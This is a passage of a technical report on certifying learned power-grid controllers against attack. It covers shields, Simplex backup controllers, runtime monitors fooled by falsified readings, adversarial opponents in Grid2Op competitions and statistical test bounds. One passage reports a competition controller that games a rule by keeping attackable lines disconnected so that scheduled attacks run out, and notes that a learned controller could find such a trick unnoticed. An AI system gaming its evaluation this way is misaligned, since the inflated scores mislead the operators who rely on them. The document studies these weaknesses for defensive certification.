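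Hsain and Almuhammadi repeated the calculation with four changes to the network or the rules. They then trained an attacking and a defending reinforcement-learning agent to play inside each winning region, and measured the share of hosts that stayed clean.

| Configuration | Winning positions | Defender's actions still permitted | Hosts clean on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
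| Many more links between hosts | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| Unlimited attempts to take hosts down | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts need to keep running | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| One forgotten link removed | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

All five configurations are defensible. The network with many more links and the one with a link removed differ by only 548 winning positions, yet the defender kept 22.7 per cent of hosts clean in the first and 80.7 per cent in the second. The extra links let the intruder spread faster but don't remove any of the defender's actions, so they hardly change which positions the defender can hold.

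The requirement also permits the poor result because a compromised host still counts as running. Four of the five hosts can be compromised as long as the fifth is the database or the backup server. A yes-or-no certificate shows that the defender can keep meeting the requirement, but not how well the system works while it does. For a grid, this is another reason to set limits on unserved energy as well as frequency.

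The size of the winning region can also be misleading. When Hsain and Almuhammadi required only two running hosts, the region grew by 43 per cent because that requirement is easier to meet. They also prove that taking moves away from the attacker never shrinks the region, so modelling a weaker attacker can make the result look better but never worse.

The percentages of clean hosts are weaker evidence than the verdicts. They are averages over ten training runs, and both agents still chose about one move in ten at random during measurement. A more capable attacker might leave fewer hosts clean.

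### What the game leaves out for a grid

The game assumes that both sides see the full position. In the network study, an intruder can be present on a host without the defender's knowledge, yet the calculation lets the defender's strategy depend on whether this is the case. The calculation may therefore find a defence that relies on information a real defender lacks. If it finds no defence, that result still holds, because a defender who sees less cannot do better. In the town example, a false reading of "full" could stop the controller from recharging an empty battery, and the attacker could then cause a blackout in one move.

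A real attacker may open three breakers before the controller reacts to the first. A turn-based model can allow for this if each attacker turn includes everything the attacker could do during the controller's response time. The claim then has to include the response time, because an attacker can do more per turn against a slower controller.

Frequency and battery charge vary continuously, so a game with discrete positions has to divide them into steps and treat a step as unsafe if any value in it is unsafe. Finer steps give a more accurate answer but multiply the number of positions. Even without frequency, the test grid that Bienstock and Verma used has 186 lines, which allow about 10⁵⁶ combinations of open and closed lines. The game also assumes that every move works, but a real breaker may jam.

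Hsain and Almuhammadi suggest N-k analysis as an application, because the N-k rule already defines which failures to consider. A game would also need a rule for whether the attacker can disconnect the k components again after the operator reconnects them.

For linear equations, Athanasopoulos and colleagues use an invariant region, the continuous counterpart of a winning region, without dividing the variables into steps. They need to check only the corners of the region, of the disturbances and of the attack set, because every other case is a weighted average of corners. But the defender chooses only from regions whose sides have fixed directions. A negative margin therefore proves that no region with those side directions works, but a region of another shape might still exist.

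Athanasopoulos and colleagues' calculation also assumes that the controller is designed with knowledge of which attack set the attacker has chosen. They note that a controller designed before that choice may have a smaller margin. Most attack responders are in this second position, because they have to act before anyone knows what kind of attack is under way.

Operators can sometimes enlarge the winning region by adding defensive moves. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Controlled Islanding in the Presence of Adversaries* (2021) models an attacker who takes over substations and disconnects lines, and an operator who responds by splitting the grid into islands. The attacker considers the likely split when choosing targets, so the modelled defence does not rely on surprise.

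### From a winning region to a shield

The winning region also provides a shield, the filter that lets a learned controller take only actions already shown to be safe. For each position in the region, an engineer lists the actions that lead to another position in the region. In the original town example, the shield lets the controller fill the battery but not sell the energy. Every position in the region has at least one allowed action, because step 3 would otherwise have marked that position.

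The learned controller chooses freely from the permitted actions. If it proposes a blocked one, the shield substitutes a permitted one. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds even if the controller keeps learning. It still depends on the model, on correct readings and on equipment that carries out commands.

A shield restricts useful actions along with dangerous ones. For example, the town's battery can never sell energy, even if no attack comes. In the network study, the shield left the defender 72 per cent of its actions on the original network, but only 46 per cent when the intruder could take hosts down without limit.

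Some researchers also use the word "shield" for filters that have no proof of safety. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained one network to recognise dangerous states and another to take over when the first detected one. In tests on 20 controllers for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft, this defence succeeded in 82.6 to 100 per cent of cases. The method doesn't need equations describing the system, which helps when nobody has a good model of it. On an F-16 model, the success rate was 96.4 per cent, so an attacker could still look for the cases where the defence fails.

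### A backup controller for a microgrid

Solving a game for a whole grid is usually impractical. A backup controller is more practical because engineers only have to prove that one simple controller works from a known set of states. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, and *S3A* (2012) lists earlier uses of it in pacemakers and aircraft electronics. In each control period, the architecture works as follows.

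1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor reads the state of the system and predicts the effect of that action.
3. If the action could lead to a state from which the backup cannot keep the system safe, the monitor rejects it and the backup takes over.
4. The learned controller resumes once the system is well away from danger.

Engineers call a state recoverable if the backup could take over from it and keep the system safe. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the monitor accepts only actions that lead to recoverable states, the backup can always take over in time. This holds regardless of how the learned controller works.

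Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied this design to a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. Their system, Bb-Simplex, must keep the voltage of the solar inverter within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The learned controller is a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 units. The backup is a droop controller, a standard type that changes the voltage v according to

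dv/dt = v* − v + λ(Q* − Q),

where v* is the target voltage, Q is the inverter's reactive power, Q* is its target and λ sets the strength of the response. If the inverter supplies more reactive power than its target, the controller lowers the voltage.

The proof that the backup controller keeps the voltage in its band uses a barrier function h, which is positive in recoverable states. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts h one period ahead from its current value and rates of change, then subtracts a bound on the prediction error. If the result is zero or less, the backup takes over. For example, if h is 0.010 and falling by 2 per second, it would be about 0.0036 after 3.2 milliseconds. With an error bound of 0.004, it might be negative by then, so the monitor switches to the backup. It also switches when the state nears the edge of the range for which the error bound was calculated.

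To test whether the monitor switches too early, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural network with a controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the backup took over after 127.4 periods on average. The voltage would have left its band after 130.2 periods, only about nine milliseconds later.

Damare and colleagues then searched from 100,000 starting states for inputs that would make the neural network fail, and found five. All five broke the voltage limit when the network ran alone, but none did with the backup in place, and the network usually resumed control within 60 milliseconds. They also retrained the network while the backup was running. When the backup kept control for long enough each time, the retrained network no longer failed on any of the five.

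With only five test cases, the proof is more important than the tests. But the researchers calculated the proof's error bound with an optimiser that can stop at a local maximum. If the true error is larger than the bound, the monitor could switch too late. They also considered only runs in which the battery never changes between charging and discharging, although an attacker who took over the battery might make it change between the two. An attack that disconnected the diesel generator would change the equations, so the barrier would need a new proof.

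The learned controller brought the voltage close to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the backup. This modest gain of 32 milliseconds may not justify the added complexity. The case for a learned controller is stronger where the backup would disconnect customers.

### Holding suspicious commands for a second check

Attackers with an operator's password can send harmful commands without attacking the learned controller. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Identifying What’s ‘Not Normal’ Could Help Protect Electric Power Systems* (2024) explains that grid equipment may carry out operators' commands without checking that they are safe. A correctly formed, authorised command to open a breaker can still cause a blackout if certain other equipment is out of service.

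In 2026, Georgia Tech presented GridLogic, a system with a neural network that uses current demand and generation to estimate how secure the grid is. The network was trained on simulations of thousands of operating conditions. If it flags a command as potentially harmful, GridLogic holds the command until a human operator or a second automated system has checked it. A chip with a physical fingerprint that attackers cannot copy protects the keys used for this exchange.

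GridLogic resembles a shield, but it uses a learned estimate instead of the winning region, so a harmful command could pass if the estimate is wrong. The network works without a detailed model of the grid's layout, so it doesn't depend on some of the data an attacker might corrupt. But the same demand and generation can be safe with every line in service and unsafe with one out, and the network may not be able to distinguish these cases without the layout.

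Holding a command for human approval suits actions that can wait, such as disconnecting a line for maintenance, but could be harmful in an emergency. In the 1,000 MW example grid, frequency leaves its band two-thirds of a second after a 100 MW jump in demand, so an order to discharge the batteries can't wait for approval. An attacker might also try to get the defender's emergency commands flagged. A certificate would have to state which commands the system may hold, for how long, and what happens if nobody responds.

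The tool has not yet been through its main tests. Georgia Tech plans to have a third party try to break into the system and to hold a field demonstration with Marietta Power, a local utility.

### Whether the monitor and backup are enough

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that would certify a controller that current methods cannot verify by verifying its monitor, switching logic and backup instead. This approach suits controllers that respond to attacks because a backup such as a droop controller is far easier to analyse than a neural network. But the argument for it holds only if the monitor receives the true state of the grid, the switch happens in time and the backup can withstand the attack.

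It also assumes that the monitor and the backup are running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must work correctly in every control period, and that a fault in the operating system can crash them. *S3A* describes designs that put them on a separate chip, and its own monitor watches the computer's behaviour as well as the physical system. A separate chip isn't enough if both controllers rely on the same network link. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what the safety case must examine, such as shared sensors, power supplies, processors, communication and timing.

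### False readings in the monitor

In the microgrid tests, the monitor always read the true state. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, examines what happens when an attacker falsifies the monitor's readings. The paper is about a learned controller that shares traffic between radio cells in mobile-phone networks, but its argument also applies to power grids.

A monitor can handle an attack that changes real conditions more easily than one that falsifies readings. If an attacker switches on thousands of heaters, the meters correctly show the higher demand, and the monitor can react. But if an attacker corrupts enough sensors to make a safe state and an unsafe one look identical, the monitor must either risk missing the unsafe state or hand control to the backup when nothing is wrong.

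A monitor can tolerate more false readings than a full estimate of the state can, because it only has to determine whether the system is near a limit. At the junction with three meters, where one false reading meant that the figures didn't add up, the true total was either about 151 or about 180 MW. If the limit is 200 MW, both totals are below it, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish between them. If the limit is 170 MW, the true total may be above it, so the monitor has to switch to the backup controller.

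In Al-Eryani's example with six radio cells and eight measurement channels, a monitor could recover the full state with at most one corrupted channel, track a single cell with at most two, and track the total traffic with at most three. Trusted sensors helped even more. With a third trusted sensor, the monitor could work even if the attacker corrupted all six other channels. A few well-protected meters could probably help grid operators a lot in the same way.

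Al-Eryani compared five monitors in a simulated attack where the limit was 1.

| Rule for switching to the backup | Highest value reached | When the backup took over |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the state that the attacker wants it to see | 52.9 | never |
| Use the single state that best fits all the readings | 0.77 | step 14 |
| Switch whenever the state is uncertain | 0.23 | step 5 |
| Switch if any possible state is too close to the limit | 0.58 | step 13 |
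| The same, but ignoring the age of the readings | 18.5 | step 18 |

Checking every possible state kept the system safe and left the learned controller in charge eight steps longer than switching at the first sign of uncertainty. The best-fit rule also worked in this test, but it is not guaranteed to work against other attacks. The simulations had no measurement noise. With noise, the monitor could wrongly exclude the true state, so the certificate would have to include the probability of that error.

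The number of corrupted sensors that a monitor can tolerate is uncertain. Al-Eryani found that model errors of a fraction of a per cent could change the calculated number threefold. A certificate should therefore state how much model error its number allows for.

### Switching in time

The last monitor in the table failed because its readings were out of date. The system passed the limit at step 16, but the backup did not take over until step 18. Switching exactly at the limit would also have been too late if the backup needed time to take effect.

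In the example grid, suppose the attacker adds 100 MW of demand while the learned controller wrongly charges the batteries at 200 MW. The shortage is 300 MW, and by the inertia formula frequency falls by 2.25 Hz per second. If measuring the frequency, switching controllers and reversing the batteries take 0.2 seconds in total, frequency falls 0.45 Hz in that time. To keep it above 59.5 Hz, the monitor would have to switch to the backup at 59.95 Hz. Ordinary fluctuations could reach that level, so the backup would often be in control when there was no attack.

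The operator could instead limit what the learned controller can do. If it can charge the batteries at no more than 50 MW, the worst shortage is 150 MW, the frequency falls about another 0.23 Hz, and the monitor can wait until 59.73 Hz. The backup keeps the full 200 MW. Al-Eryani requires in general that the backup have more power than the learned controller, because otherwise it cannot undo the controller's actions.

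Such a design also tolerates little delay, since the margin in the microgrid tests was only nine milliseconds. Control-room readings would arrive far too late, so the monitor and backup must be installed beside the equipment they control.

### Attacks that trigger the backup

Even with a perfect monitor, an attacker can influence when the backup runs. In Al-Eryani's analysis, an attacker who can push the system to the switching threshold can force the switch at will. An attacker may want to do this because a backup is simple, may follow published rules and is easier to predict than a neural network. The attacker could first trigger the switch and then exploit the backup.

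Engineers therefore have to prove the backup safe against every move the attacker can still make. The proof for the microgrid's droop controller does not meet this requirement, because it covers only its normal equations, which include no attacker. Fixed load shedding would not meet it either if the attacker could switch appliances off just after the relays had disconnected customers.

A backup controller can keep the grid safe while providing poor service. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a monitor could reject every command from the learned controller. The paper therefore also requires that a sufficiently well-designed learned controller stay in control.

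Suppose the example grid's backup disconnects 50 MW of customers whenever it runs, and runs for at least five minutes each time to avoid rapid switching. Each activation leaves about 4.2 MWh unserved. An attacker who triggers it five times in an hour causes a loss of 20.8 MWh, which exceeds the 20 MWh limit even though frequency stays within its band.

If the monitor measured only frequency, the learned controller could also disconnect customers needlessly without triggering the backup. The monitor should therefore keep a running total of unserved energy. If the backup might leave 17 MWh unserved while dealing with the worst attack, it has to take over before the learned controller has used more than 3 MWh of the limit. An operator who has verified only the monitor and the backup can guarantee only that the total stays within the limit. Any claim that the learned controller serves customers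 better needs evidence about the learned controller itself.

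## Testing against simulated attackers and real equipment

When no proof covers a learned controller, evidence about it has to come from tests. Testers can choose situations at random to test it against random faults, because those faults also occur by chance, but to test it against attacks they have to search for the most harmful situation. A good result against attacks may only mean that they did not search hard enough.

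### Searching for an attack

In the simplest search, a program repeatedly picks a random attack from the attack set and simulates it. Random trials require no knowledge of the controller and can be used to put a statistical bound on how often it fails. But they seldom find a rare weakness, as with the 200-line grid.

An optimiser uses each result to choose the next attack. To falsify readings, it changes one input at a time, measures how the controller's output changes, and then shifts all the inputs in the most harmful direction. Testing each input slightly higher and slightly lower would take 190 runs per round, or about 0.04 seconds, for the battery controller that Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues trained. This kind of search usually targets one decision at a time, so it can miss an attack that looks harmless at first but causes a blackout an hour later.

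A trained opponent can find such delayed attacks. It is a second learned program, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. Let θ be the controller's weights, ψ the opponent's weights and J(θ, ψ) the controller's average total reward when the two meet. Training the opponent means looking for

min over ψ of J(θ, ψ)

while θ stays fixed. Over many simulated attacks, the opponent learns what works against this particular controller and when to strike. Adversarial training also uses the opponent to improve the controller, and looks for

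max over θ of [ min over ψ of J(θ, ψ) ].

Training solves both problems only approximately, so the true worst case may be worse than anything the opponent found. A search therefore complements a proof:

worst loss found ≤ true worst loss ≤ proven bound.

Suppose a requirement allows 20 MWh of unserved energy. If the worst attack found causes 14 MWh and the proven upper bound is 19 MWh, the controller passes. If the bound is instead 60 MWh, engineers don't know whether the controller is unsafe or the proof is too loose. A longer search could show that the controller is unsafe by finding an attack that leaves more than 20 MWh unserved, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that it is safe.

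### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

Many published tests of learned grid controllers use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), the simulator models the current that each line can carry, how quickly generators can change their output and how long operators must wait before reconnecting a line. It also simulates maintenance and sudden outages. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and the resulting cascade can end the run.

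Grid2Op has mainly been used for the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which RTE and its partners began in 2019. The table draws on two accounts of the series, *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) and *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025), and on the 2026 entry described below.

| Competition | Grid | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 junctions, 20 lines | First competition |
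| WCCI 2020 | 36 junctions, 59 lines | Larger grid |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 36 junctions, 59 lines | An opponent that disconnects lines |
| WCCI 2022 | 118 junctions, 186 lines | More renewable generation and storage |
| AI4RealNet 2026 | 118 junctions | A separate opponent in each region |

Competitors do not see the final test cases in advance. In 2019, the organisers ranked them on ten secret scenarios, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). The team that won the NeurIPS competition came from the technology company Baidu and had no expertise in power systems. In their review, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers nevertheless envisage assistants for human operators rather than fully autonomous control.

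L2RPN scores are weak evidence of how a controller would respond in the first seconds of an attack. The Grid2Op simulation moves forward five minutes at a time and calculates flows after the grid has settled, so it would not show frequency leaving its band within the first second. In the 2026 competition, controllers can reroute power, adjust generators, cut back renewable output and use storage, but they cannot shed load, so the test does not show whether they would disconnect the right customers.

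### Training against a fixed opponent

For the NeurIPS competition, Omnes and colleagues wanted controllers to learn N-1 behaviour, which means keeping the grid ready for the loss of any line, without simulating every possible loss during operation. The opponent attacked once a day and could target only ten lines, all of which were already taken out of service for maintenance from time to time. They kept the choice of line random so that competitors could not predict it, and made sure that no line was attacked far more often than the others. They did not train an opponent, because that would have required a range of reliable controllers to train it against.

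Omnes and colleagues tested whether the controllers had learned N-1 behaviour by running them for 24 simulated weeks without the opponent and applying the N-1 score that puts most weight on the worst lines. The competition's top scorer was the best prepared in almost every week. For each of the ten lines, a disconnection was less likely to cause an overload than under a simple program that only reconnected lines. But no controller stayed prepared throughout the weeks of highest demand.

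This is evidence of N-1 behaviour for only ten of the grid's 59 lines. The measure also covers only preparation, because it records overloads before the controller can respond. It may therefore underrate a controller that recovers well.

### An opponent that learns

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an opponent and used it against the winners of both 2020 competitions. The winner of the WCCI competition came from KAIST, a Korean university. The opponent could disconnect a line every 50 steps, or about every four hours. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days).

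| Opponent | KAIST controller, 14 junctions | KAIST controller, 36 junctions | NeurIPS winner, 36 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random line | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Trained | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Against the trained opponent, the NeurIPS winner lasted only 35 minutes on average. For the KAIST controller, much of the damage came from how often the attacks occurred. On the larger grid, random disconnections every four hours cut its survival from 738 steps to 55, and training the opponent cut it by only another 20 steps. Which line the opponent disconnected mattered far more for the NeurIPS winner.

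Pan and colleagues also tested whether an opponent needs access to the controller it will attack, by training opponents against one controller and using them against another. The KAIST controller lasted 790 steps without attacks. It lasted 18 steps against the opponent trained on it, 118 against one trained on the third-placed WCCI entry and 444 against one trained on a simple baseline. The third-placed entry lasted 186 steps against the opponent trained on it, but only 98 against the one trained on the KAIST controller. Pan and colleagues conclude that the opponents had learned which lines are critical to the grid, and that keeping the controller's code secret is not a sufficient defence.

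They then retrained the KAIST controller against different opponents. The table again shows steps survived on the 36-junction grid.

| Opponent in training | No attack | Random line | Random, favouring loaded lines | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained opponent | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

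Training against the learned opponent helped in every test, including the one without attacks. Training against random opponents helped against random attacks but gave no protection against the learned opponent. The controller trained on random disconnections lasted 24 steps against the learned opponent, down from 46 before that training.

The best version lasted only about 28 hours of the three days under the learned attack. That figure may be too favourable, because the attacker stayed fixed while the controller trained against it. An attacker could retrain against the improved controller. Pan and colleagues left the full contest, in which both sides keep learning, to future work.

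### Results since 2025

Later evaluations have found similar weaknesses. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports on a dozen variants of a learned controller for the 14-junction grid with an opponent. None completed an episode, and each survived for only about 5 per cent of the steps.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, altered the controller's readings rather than the grid itself. They tested a published controller on the 14-junction grid over 35 episodes of up to four weeks. With random measurement errors or readings falsified by an optimiser, the controller kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and survival time in most cases. A trained opponent reduced both to below 30 per cent of their normal levels.

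The comparison is not quite fair to the optimiser, which could change readings by at most 10 per cent, while the trained opponent could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. A simple range check might catch some of these replacements. The timing of the attacks probably also contributed to the damage. The trained opponent changed 53 of the controller's actions per 1,000 steps, while the heaviest random errors changed 34 and did far less damage.

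The strength of the attack used in training also matters for voltage control. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compares controllers trained on false readings from a one-step optimiser with controllers trained on false readings from a stronger, multi-step one. When each controller faced the attack used to train the other, the one trained on stronger attacks still limited voltage violations, although it operated its switches about 40 per cent more often. The one trained on weaker attacks could not compensate for the stronger ones.

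The most encouraging result comes from *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), in which a controller steers wind turbines to increase their combined output while an opponent falsifies its readings, for example by making one turbine's power read zero. The two sides were trained in turn, so each had to respond to the other's latest improvement. With the resulting controller, the farm produced 8 per cent more power in the worst case than a farm without steering. Controllers trained by two other methods lost 32 and 39 per cent in their worst cases. The comparison covers only the opponents trained in the study, and lost output at a wind farm is a much smaller problem than a grid blackout.

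None of these studies shows a controller keeping a transmission grid running against an opponent trained to defeat that controller. Tjhay and colleagues also do not set a passing score for certification. They propose to work out thresholds with the people who would have to rely on them.

### How a weak opponent inflates the score

A controller can score highly because the test is easy. In the 2026 L2RPN competition, a controller with no learned decision rule completed 189 of 208 final scenarios. It lists promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*).

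The controller also exploits a competition rule. Each region has its own opponent, which attacks about every 32 hours and may disconnect any line on a fixed list. If a line on that list is already out of service when an attack is due, the software cancels the attack, but it still counts as one of the opponent's scheduled attacks, which eventually run out. So the controller tries to keep one listed line per region disconnected whenever the grid can spare it.

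Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the competition's rule. A real attacker would not stop just because one line was already open, and might welcome it, since the grid would have less spare capacity. The 189 completed scenarios therefore overstate how well the controller would withstand attacks. A learned controller could discover the same trick during training without its designers noticing.

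Other tests restrict the opponent more openly. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the opponent disconnects a line picked at random from a list and must wait between attacks, and the line reconnects automatically after each attack. After the 2015 cyber-attack in Ukraine, by contrast, staff had to restore power by hand.

Pan and colleagues let their simulated attacker target about a sixth of the grid's lines, after excluding any line whose loss immediately blacked out the grid. The exclusion makes sense for comparing controllers, because none of them could have prevented those blackouts. For certification, however, the excluded lines are the most important finding, because they show that the simulated grid does not even meet the N-1 rule.

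Some tests don't include a simulated attacker. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) disconnected a line on the 14-junction grid in each of 20 episodes. A controller with a safety filter survived all 200 steps every time, while an unfiltered one lasted about 50 steps. On a larger grid, every version survived all the steps, including the unfiltered one, so that test was too easy to show a difference between them. The paper still contains placeholder notes for its charts, so its numbers need independent confirmation.

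### What a fair test gives the attacker

A fair test gives the simulated attacker access to the controller's weights, its training method and any shield, monitor or backup around it, because a real attacker might steal these or train a good copy of the controller. Testing without this access shows how long secrecy would help, and the results on opponents trained against other controllers suggest that secrecy may not help much.

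The attacker should also have many tries, and must be able to start again after every change to the controller. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers against each controller they tested on simulated robots, whereas earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200. The attackers varied in method and in training settings such as the learning rate. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one controller often failed against another, so a tester who reuses settings from an earlier study may wrongly conclude that an unsafe controller is robust.

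One controller for a walking robot scored 5,781 without an attack. Its score fell by 19 per cent to 4,701 against the strongest attackers of one type, and by 72 per cent to 1,624 against another type. In a different task, the controller that scored highest without an attack scored lowest under attack.

These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, whose opponents worked well against controllers they had not been trained against, but the attacks are different. Every controller on a grid depends on the same critical lines, so an attacker that learns where those lines are can use that knowledge against any controller. False readings exploit the way one particular neural network responds. Andam and colleagues also compared training settings rather than reusing the trained attackers. A grid test should therefore try attackers trained against other controllers and also train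 new ones.

Andam and colleagues warn against reporting the average result over all attackers, because a controller with a good average can still fail completely against a few of them. They recommend reporting the lowest score or the average over the worst few per cent. A certificate against attacks needs the lowest score, since one successful attacker is enough to cause harm.

The tester must also state the attacker's limits, which should match the attack set in the certificate. Haider and colleagues state them for their sensor-shuffling defence. They assume the attacker can change readings only gradually and cannot work out the full order of the shuffled sensors before the next set of data arrives, 17 to 33 milliseconds later. They justify the time limit by the 17 to 92 milliseconds the control room needs to match a smaller group of sensors, but an attacker with a faster computer might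 need less time. Stating the limit lets an operator judge whether it is realistic.

A thorough search takes a lot of computing time. Testing six controllers took Andam and colleagues about 8,300 processor-hours for each type of robot, and a detailed grid simulation can be far slower. To save time, they tried picking training settings at random, but up to 56 random choices never produced a stronger attacker than a systematic search over 432 choices. A test report should therefore state how many attackers the testers trained and how long they searched, as well as the worst result.

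### What a clean test record proves

The 3/n bound on the failure rate follows from a short calculation. Suppose a controller fails in a share p of all situations and the tester draws n situations independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true failure rate were higher than this p, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent.

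| Trials without a failure | Failure rate below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Most published tests fall near the top of this table. Malik's 20 clean episodes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a more demanding opponent, which can disconnect up to three lines at once in different areas, but evaluates on only five episodes. A controller that survived all five could still have a failure rate as high as 45 per cent.

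Each of those five week-long episodes has 2,017 steps but counts as one trial, because consecutive steps share the same weather, demand and damage. Episodes from the same simulated winter may not be fully independent either.

If no trial in n fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is at most 0.1 per cent takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. The tester has to fix the number of trials beforehand and report every failure. Suppose a company keeps submitting new versions of a controller that each fail 0.1 per cent of the time. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 51 per cent. If the company retrains the controller on the failed cases and then repeats the same trials, passing them all is very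 weak evidence. Each new version needs fresh trials, and the tester has to adjust the bound for the earlier attempts.

The bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the trials. If the controller passes 3,000 attacks drawn at random from a set of a million equally likely ones, up to about 1,000 of the million could still cause a blackout, and an attacker needs only one. The trials provide no evidence about kinds of attack that the tester's program never generates.

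Testing with trained attackers instead of random attacks does not remove this limit. If 2,328 attackers drawn at random from a large population all failed, it is likely that fewer than about 0.13 per cent of that population would succeed. But a real attacker is not drawn at random from that population and may use a method that none of its members used. A statistical bound is therefore suitable for faults, faulty sensors and ordinary operation. For attacks, the certifier needs a proof or must state plainly that the certificate is based on a search for successful attacks.

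### Where simulators mislead

Many controllers and safety filters use a model of the grid to predict the effect of an action. In a simulated test, that model often uses the same equations as the test. Malik's filter checks each action with Grid2Op's forward simulation, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller also relies on such a simulation. The predictions can miss an unexpected outage, but they always use the simulated grid's correct physical properties. On a real grid, a line may have less capacity than its records show, and an inverter may react differently from how its manual describes.

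Testers can reduce this problem by running the controller on one simulator and the grid on another, with different values for line properties, inertia and delays. For a controller that responds to attacks, at least one simulator has to track frequency and voltage over fractions of a second and include the protection relays. If the controller passes on one simulator and fails on the other, engineers know which part of the model to measure on the real grid.

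### Hardware-in-the-loop tests and cyber ranges

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real control equipment to a simulated grid. It can reveal slow calculations, late or missing messages, and devices that interpret a command differently from the simulator. How much it reveals depends on which equipment is real. Maiti and Dey's test, for example, included no relays or breakers.

Haider and colleagues found that each reshuffling of the sensors took less than 18 milliseconds on average, but left what they call a blind window, averaging 2.6 per cent of the three-second cycle, or about 78 milliseconds. A random fault has a 2.6 per cent chance of falling in that window, but an attacker who could work out the timing might hit it every time, so tests should include attacks aimed at it.

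Some laboratories go further and connect a real inverter or battery to the simulated grid through a power amplifier. This tests the device's own behaviour, but the rest of the grid is still simulated.

A cyber range is an isolated copy of an operator's computers, networks and control equipment that security specialists can attack without putting customers at risk. It can reveal routes that a simulation leaves out, because in a simulation the tester decides what the attacker can reach. If the specialists reach the batteries through a forgotten maintenance link, the certificate's attack set is too small, however well the controller performs against the attacks in it.

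Ranges can also show physical effects that a model may leave out. In 2007, Idaho National Laboratory's Aurora test showed that commands sent to a breaker can wreck a diesel generator. Starting in 2018, the US defence research agency DARPA had crews from electricity companies try to restore power on an isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while another team attacked it. A learned controller could take part in similar trials. But each trial takes weeks to prepare, so a range provides a handful of attacks rather than thousands, and a controller's success against ten attacks supports only a weak statistical claim.

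### Exercises and shadow operation

Large exercises test the people around the controller. In GridEx, which NERC's information-sharing centre has organised every two years since 2011, utilities and government agencies across North America respond to a simulated attack. They practise making decisions and communicating with each other, without operating their real breakers.

An exercise of this kind could include a learned controller that has just cut power to part of a city. Staff would have to find out why, decide whether to trust the controller and, if necessary, switch it off. This could reveal that nobody on the night shift has the authority to disable the controller, or that two companies' controllers are working against each other. The exercise would not show whether the controller's action was right, because the organisers write the attack and its consequences in advance.

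In shadow operation, the controller receives live readings from the real grid and records what it would do, but sends no commands to equipment. Human operators and existing protection relays continue to control the grid. Engineers can see how the controller handles missing data, maintenance and unusual weather, and how often it would have cut off customers unnecessarily. They can compare its slower decisions, such as rerouting power around an overloaded line, with those of the operators, but they have to compare decisions made within seconds with the relays' responses.

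The 3/n bound is useful here because ordinary disturbances are frequent. If a grid has 1,000 a year and the controller proposes no harmful action in one year, the rate of harmful proposals is probably below 0.3 per cent, or three a year. This assumes that the disturbances are independent and that the following year resembles the first. Engineers also have to judge the proposals by simulation, because they are never carried out on the grid. For the same reason, shadow operation cannot reveal an unstable closed loop, such as the inverter that overcorrects a little more at every step.

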